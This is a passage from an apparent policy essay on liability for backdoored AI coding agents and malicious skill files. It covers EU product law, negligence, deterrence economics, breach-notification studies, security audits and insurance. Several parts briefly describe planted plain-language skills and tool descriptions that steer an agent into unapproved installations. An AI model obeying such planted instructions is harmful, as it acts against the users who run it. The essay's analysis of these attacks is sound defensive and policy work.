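A victim might also want to sue whoever supplied the instructions. That is pointless when an unknown attacker planted the file, but the supplier could also be a company that distributes a harmful skill. Many skills are mostly plain English, and European law may not treat those as products. The Product Liability Directive's exclusion of information may cover them, and the Cyber Resilience Act defines software as the part of an information system that "consists of computer code".

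The EU's Court of Justice made a similar distinction in 2021, under the old product liability law. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader had a toxic reaction. The court held that the wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. An American appeals court had reached much the same result in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), in which two people nearly died after relying on a guide to wild mushrooms. But that court distinguished the guide from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools.

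A skill seems closer to a chart than to a mushroom guide, because its purpose is to direct a machine rather than to convey ideas. The best counterargument is that a skill's author has less control over the result than a programmer has over code, because a model interprets the text and may refuse to follow it, as Claude Code did in about half of Forever Security's attempts.

Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, distinguishes a skill's prose from the scripts it often includes. Ordinary analysis tools can examine the scripts before they run, but the effect of the prose depends on the model and on everything else it has read. Metere concludes that a skill is "not a passive document". Google Cloud similarly sorts the files that agents rely on by whether they execute, instruct, connect or extend. The legal definitions fit files that execute but are hard to apply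 to files that instruct. Tool servers raise the same difficulty because, as Yang and colleagues point out, the model treats a tool's description as trusted text. A description can therefore misdirect an agent even if the tool's code is harmless.

The table gives the likely position under the two EU laws. Only the second row is seriously open to dispute.

| Item | Is it a product? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
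| A company's skill that includes scripts | Yes | The scripts are computer code |
| A company's skill written only in plain language | Doubtful | It may count as information |
| Plain-language instructions built into a commercial harness | Yes, as part of the harness | The maker supplies them together |
| An instruction file that a team writes for its own project | No | Nobody supplies it commercially |
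| An instruction file planted by an attacker | No | The attacker isn't running a business, though the harness that obeys the file is still a product |

Other laws still cover plain text. The EU's rules for online hosts and Section 230 in the United States both apply to information, so a marketplace has the same protection and the same duties for a written skill as for a program. The main American hacking statute covers anyone who deliberately causes damage by transmitting "a program, information, code, or command", so an attacker who plants a text file can be prosecuted like one who plants malware, if the attacker can be found.

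If the maker of a plain-language skill isn't liable for a defective product, the user still has the negligence claim. There, the cautious developer was arguably careless if they installed a two-page skill without reading it, because a plain-language skill is one of the few parts of an agent that an ordinary person can read. The hands-off developer may never have known the skill existed, since the agent could have installed it and harnesses can activate skills automatically when certain words appear in a request. Neither developer had much reason to open a file in the Downloads folder that looked like somebody's engineering notes.

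Metere's proposal would make it easier to tell these cases apart. Each skill would declare what it needs to do, such as reading files, and the harness would check every action against that declaration before allowing it. A developer who accepted a skill that declared only file reading could show that they never agreed to an installation. If the harness allowed one anyway, the harness's maker would be at fault.

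## Would liability make these attacks rarer?

If courts made one harness maker pay for an installation that a user never approved, other makers would have a reason to tighten their own checks, which would also protect people who never sue.

Suppose better release security costs a publisher $50,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a backdoored release from 4% to 1%. A backdoored release would cost the publisher $500,000 in emergency work and lost customers, and cost its users $5 million. Without liability, the extra security saves the publisher an average of $15,000 a year, which is less than it costs. If the publisher also had to cover all its users' losses, the saving would be $165,000. The security would pay for itself if the publisher expected to cover at least about 23% of those losses. Damages caps, the economic loss rule and victims who never trace the theft could easily keep the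 share below that.

Liability won't deter the attackers, who already risk prison. It can only make attacks harder by pushing companies to take precautions, and the 2026 attacks suggest that precautions help. Cline's attacker needed one stolen token, while LiteLLM's October attacker needed a master key, the GitHub owner's token and two engineers' tokens. But that attacker still got in, even though LiteLLM had rebuilt its pipeline after March and had about as much reason to be careful as any lawsuit could give it.

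Attackers may also switch to software whose developers aren't liable. If commercial harnesses became hard to backdoor, small libraries and skills written by hobbyists would become more attractive targets.

### Chip cards

Something similar happened when the American card networks changed who paid for counterfeit cards. The bank that issued the card had usually paid, but from October 2015 a shop without a chip reader generally paid if a reader would have caught the counterfeit. According to the Federal Reserve, in-person card fraud fell from about $3.7 billion in 2015 to $2.9 billion in 2016. Fraud on remote purchases, where a chip doesn't help, rose from $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion, so the total went up slightly. Some of the rise in remote fraud would have happened without the new rule, because online shopping was growing.

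This precedent is encouraging for making marketplaces compare fingerprints, because that is also a single known check against a single known trick. It is less encouraging for stolen credentials, because thieves can get those in many ways.

### Laws that make companies admit a breach

Between 2003 and 2018, all fifty American states passed laws requiring companies to tell people when their data was stolen. Because the states acted at different times, researchers can compare those that had a law with those that didn't yet. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, made this comparison using Federal Trade Commission data and found a reduction in identity theft of about 6%.

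In *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, Kesari (2024) estimated the effects of the laws' separate provisions. Kesari compared each state that adopted a provision with a weighted mix of states without it, whose identity theft reports had followed a similar path before adoption. The estimated effect is the difference in reports afterwards.

| Provision | Change in reported identity theft |
|---|---|
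| Companies must tell the people affected (a state's first law) | −5.6% |
| They must also tell a state regulator | −9.6% |
| They must also tell credit reporting agencies | −7.7% |
| They must meet a fixed deadline | −9.3% |
| They must disclose theft of encrypted data if the thief could unlock it | −11.5% |
| Victims can sue | −3.4% |
| Companies must disclose even breaches they judge low-risk | +4.9% |

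Of the provisions that reduced reports of identity theft, the right to sue reduced them least. That is discouraging for supporters of liability, but the study is a weak test of it. Kesari notes that victims of a breach have trouble proving a loss that courts will recognise, so the right may have been of little use to them. Kesari also had to leave out states that added the right too recently, including California, and the data cover only reported identity theft.

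Other researchers counted breaches and found no fall in their number or size after the laws passed. The two results may be compatible, because Kesari found the largest effects in provisions that help people limit the damage, for instance by freezing their credit, and those could work without preventing any breaches. If the same holds for backdoors, the EU's reporting rules would get stolen keys replaced sooner but do little to reduce the number of poisoned releases.

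Legislators also hoped that customers would leave companies that disclosed a breach. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) found no evidence that revenue fell after disclosure.

### Whether the recommended practices work

Liability mostly pushes companies towards practices that a court or regulator would recognise, so its effect on attacks depends largely on whether those practices make software safer. The usual measure of such practices is the OpenSSF Scorecard, an automated tool that rates GitHub projects from 0 to 10 on things like whether they review code before accepting it.

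*Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (Zahan, Shohan and colleagues, 2022), an early test on only 2,422 packages, found that packages with higher scores had more reported vulnerabilities, not fewer. Its models explained only 9% to 12% of the variation, so the scores were a poor guide to how many vulnerabilities a package had. Well-run projects may also attract more people who look for flaws and report them.

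Zahan and Williams (2025), in *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption*, repeated the exercise with about 146,000 npm packages. They also counted vulnerabilities in each project's dependencies and adjusted for the project's age, size and popularity. Higher scores went with fewer open vulnerabilities and faster updates. The much larger sample makes this result more reliable, but it is still an association, and careful maintainers probably do many things that the tool doesn't measure.

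Neither study counted malicious releases. Zahan and Williams had to drop two of the practices most relevant to backdoors, signing releases and publishing from an automated build, because the tool couldn't assess them for about 97% of projects. Decent evidence links good practices to fewer accidental flaws, but there is almost none on whether they keep attackers out of publishing accounts.

### Certificates for sale

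A court can't easily judge a company's security, and a security certificate may not be reliable evidence of it. One of the Mercor suits alleges that Delve, the compliance firm behind LiteLLM's security certificates, fabricated its reports, though nobody has proved this.

Even if the fraud allegation against Delve is true, a safe-harbour law protecting any company with a valid certificate could have let LiteLLM use its certificates to block the contractors' claims over the March attack. The contractors would have had to prove the fraud before they could argue about the publishing token, and most of the evidence would have been in Delve's files.

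Such a law would also make sham certificates more valuable. If an honest audit and the repairs it calls for cost $80,000, and a sham audit brings the same immunity for $10,000, honest auditors will lose customers. Even an honest audit can miss problems, since LiteLLM's list of keys to revoke would have looked adequate to someone checking the document.

Better rules for auditors might help. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory wrongly, and the factories then cut their pollution. A safe harbour could copy all three features, though someone would have to run the fund. If companies were denied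 immunity when their certificates turned out to be false, they would also have a reason to avoid suspiciously cheap audits.

### Who knows about the Cyber Resilience Act

Fines can't deter companies that don't know about them. *2026 CRA Awareness and Readiness* (Lawson, 2026) reports on a Linux Foundation survey of 843 people in January. Two-thirds knew little or nothing about the Act, a slightly larger share than a year earlier. Of the 404 who knew at least something, 56% were unaware of the penalties. Only 41% of manufacturers expected to comply fully by December 2027. The foundation recruited respondents through its own subscribers, partner communities and social media, so software companies in general may know even less.

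The survey also comes closest to showing whether small projects will withdraw. Of 109 unpaid developers, 58% said they would keep contributing as usual, and the rest include some who were undecided. Of the whole group, 61% didn't know whether the Act affected them, and another 13% thought it applied to their contributions, although it generally exempts unpaid work. Much of the risk of withdrawal seems to come from confusion about the law, since 59% said clear information would reassure them. The Commission published its draft guidance two months later, which may have helped. Nobody appears to have counted how many maintainers have stopped.

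Lawson also gives Scorecard results for 12,863 important open-source projects. They averaged 79% for fixing known vulnerabilities but 5% for limiting what their build tokens can do and 1% for signing releases. The 1% figure is probably too low, because Scorecard looks for signatures on GitHub and most projects publish through registries. Projects with more contributing organisations tended to score better on security. Lawson takes this as a reason for companies to invest in the projects they use, which the Linux Foundation also exists to encourage. The correlation could equally mean that companies prefer to join well-run projects.

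Despite these numbers, most of the industrial equipment makers surveyed for *Effects of the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) on Industrial Equipment Manufacturing Companies* (2025) expected the Act to make their products more secure, while a few expected no real improvement. These are forecasts by companies that have to comply with it.

The EU's reporting platform should eventually produce results. It was running by mid-September, according to Markovic (2026), *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*. ComplexDiscovery, a trade publication, noted that companies initially had to fill in every report by hand and that the platform's 72-hour counter could show a report as overdue too early. The platform also didn't accept voluntary reports at launch, so a company in Anthropic's position might have had to contact a national response team directly.

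As of early December 2026, no count of the reports appears to be public. The trend report that ENISA must produce by September 2028 will be hard to interpret, because a rise in reports could mean more attacks or just more companies obeying the law.

### Lawyers and silence

Companies that expect lawsuits have a reason to write less down. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) describes how lawyers direct breach investigations so that the findings stay confidential. The practice grew stricter after a federal court ordered a company to give its investigators' report to the people suing it, according to Route Fifty's *Lawyers may be limiting threat info sharing* (2022). The study, as quoted by the technology news site The Stack, describes investigators who learned to avoid phrases such as "these are the best practices in information security".

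If the threat of lawsuits keeps publishers from reporting their failures, other publishers lose a chance to learn from them. The threat doesn't silence everyone, since LiteLLM published an account of its October failure even though its maker is being sued over the March attack. A cautious lawyer would have cut most of that account.

Fear of lawsuits seems to affect what companies record more than what they do. Most of the people Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed thought preventing attacks was well worth the risk of creating documents that could be used in court. The EU partly addresses this fear with a rule that reporting an incident doesn't in itself increase a company's liability, but a victim may still get the underlying facts through a court order. A law could go further by keeping a prompt public account of an attack out of evidence while still letting courts see the logs behind it.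 Victims would lose little, since the logs are better evidence.

### Insurance

A company with backdoored laptops could claim the cost of investigators and new credentials from its own cyber insurer without suing anyone or proving that anybody was careless. Insurers can also require precautions, such as a second login factor, before they sell a policy.

Insuring victims does little to make the publisher more careful. An insurer that pays a claim can usually take over the victim's right to sue, but any cap on damages in the victim's contract limits what the insurer can recover. Insurance therefore works better alongside liability than in place of it.

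One bad release can also reach thousands of policyholders at once. If 5% of an insurer's 10,000 customers installed it and each claimed $100,000, the insurer would owe $50 million. Fires are easier to insure because houses in different cities rarely burn down at the same time.

*Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) draws on 69 expert interviews and data on business relationships. It found that insurers send work to a small number of response firms, push down those firms' fees and appoint lawyers to direct the investigators. Insurance can therefore also limit what becomes public about attacks. But insurers see many claims, so they could publish totals for particular attacks without naming any customer.

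Insurers are also becoming warier of AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that let them exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. The clauses matter little for a typical backdoor, because such policies mainly cover injury and property damage. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for professional and directors' cover that applies to any actual or alleged use of AI. Under that exclusion, an insurer might refuse a harness maker's claim over ordinary malicious code because the code arrived inside an AI product. Makers buying cover should ask for wording that keeps tampered releases insured.

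### The study that would answer the question

No published study appears to test whether liability or regulation changes how often attackers distribute backdoored agents. Researchers could test the effect of the Cyber Resilience Act by comparing packages from commercial manufacturers with similar packages from exempt volunteers, before and after the Act applies in full in December 2027. Comparing European users with American ones wouldn't work, because makers usually ship the same release to both.

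Malicious releases are rare, so they are hard to study. If 0.5% of packages have one each year and the law halves that rate, researchers would need to follow roughly 9,400 packages in each group for a year to have a good chance of detecting the change. There are far fewer well-known coding agents than that, so the study would have to include ordinary packages.

Volunteer-maintained packages are also an imperfect comparison group. If attackers moved from commercial packages to these exempt ones, the law would look more effective than it was, because the gap in attacks between the two groups would widen even if the total stayed the same. Researchers would have to report the total as well as the gap.

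Precautions are easier to count than attacks. *The GDPR's Rules on Data Breaches* (2024) describes how the economist Raviv Murciano-Goroff used archived data to find when about 214,000 companies had updated their web servers, before and after California's breach law. Registries could support a similar study, since they record when each project adopted trusted publishing. GitHub already scans public code for leaked credentials, so it could measure how long they keep working. If LiteLLM's master key was typical, and after 2027 commercial publishers began revoking such keys within a day while volunteers didn't, that would be fairly good evidence that the law had changed something that matters.
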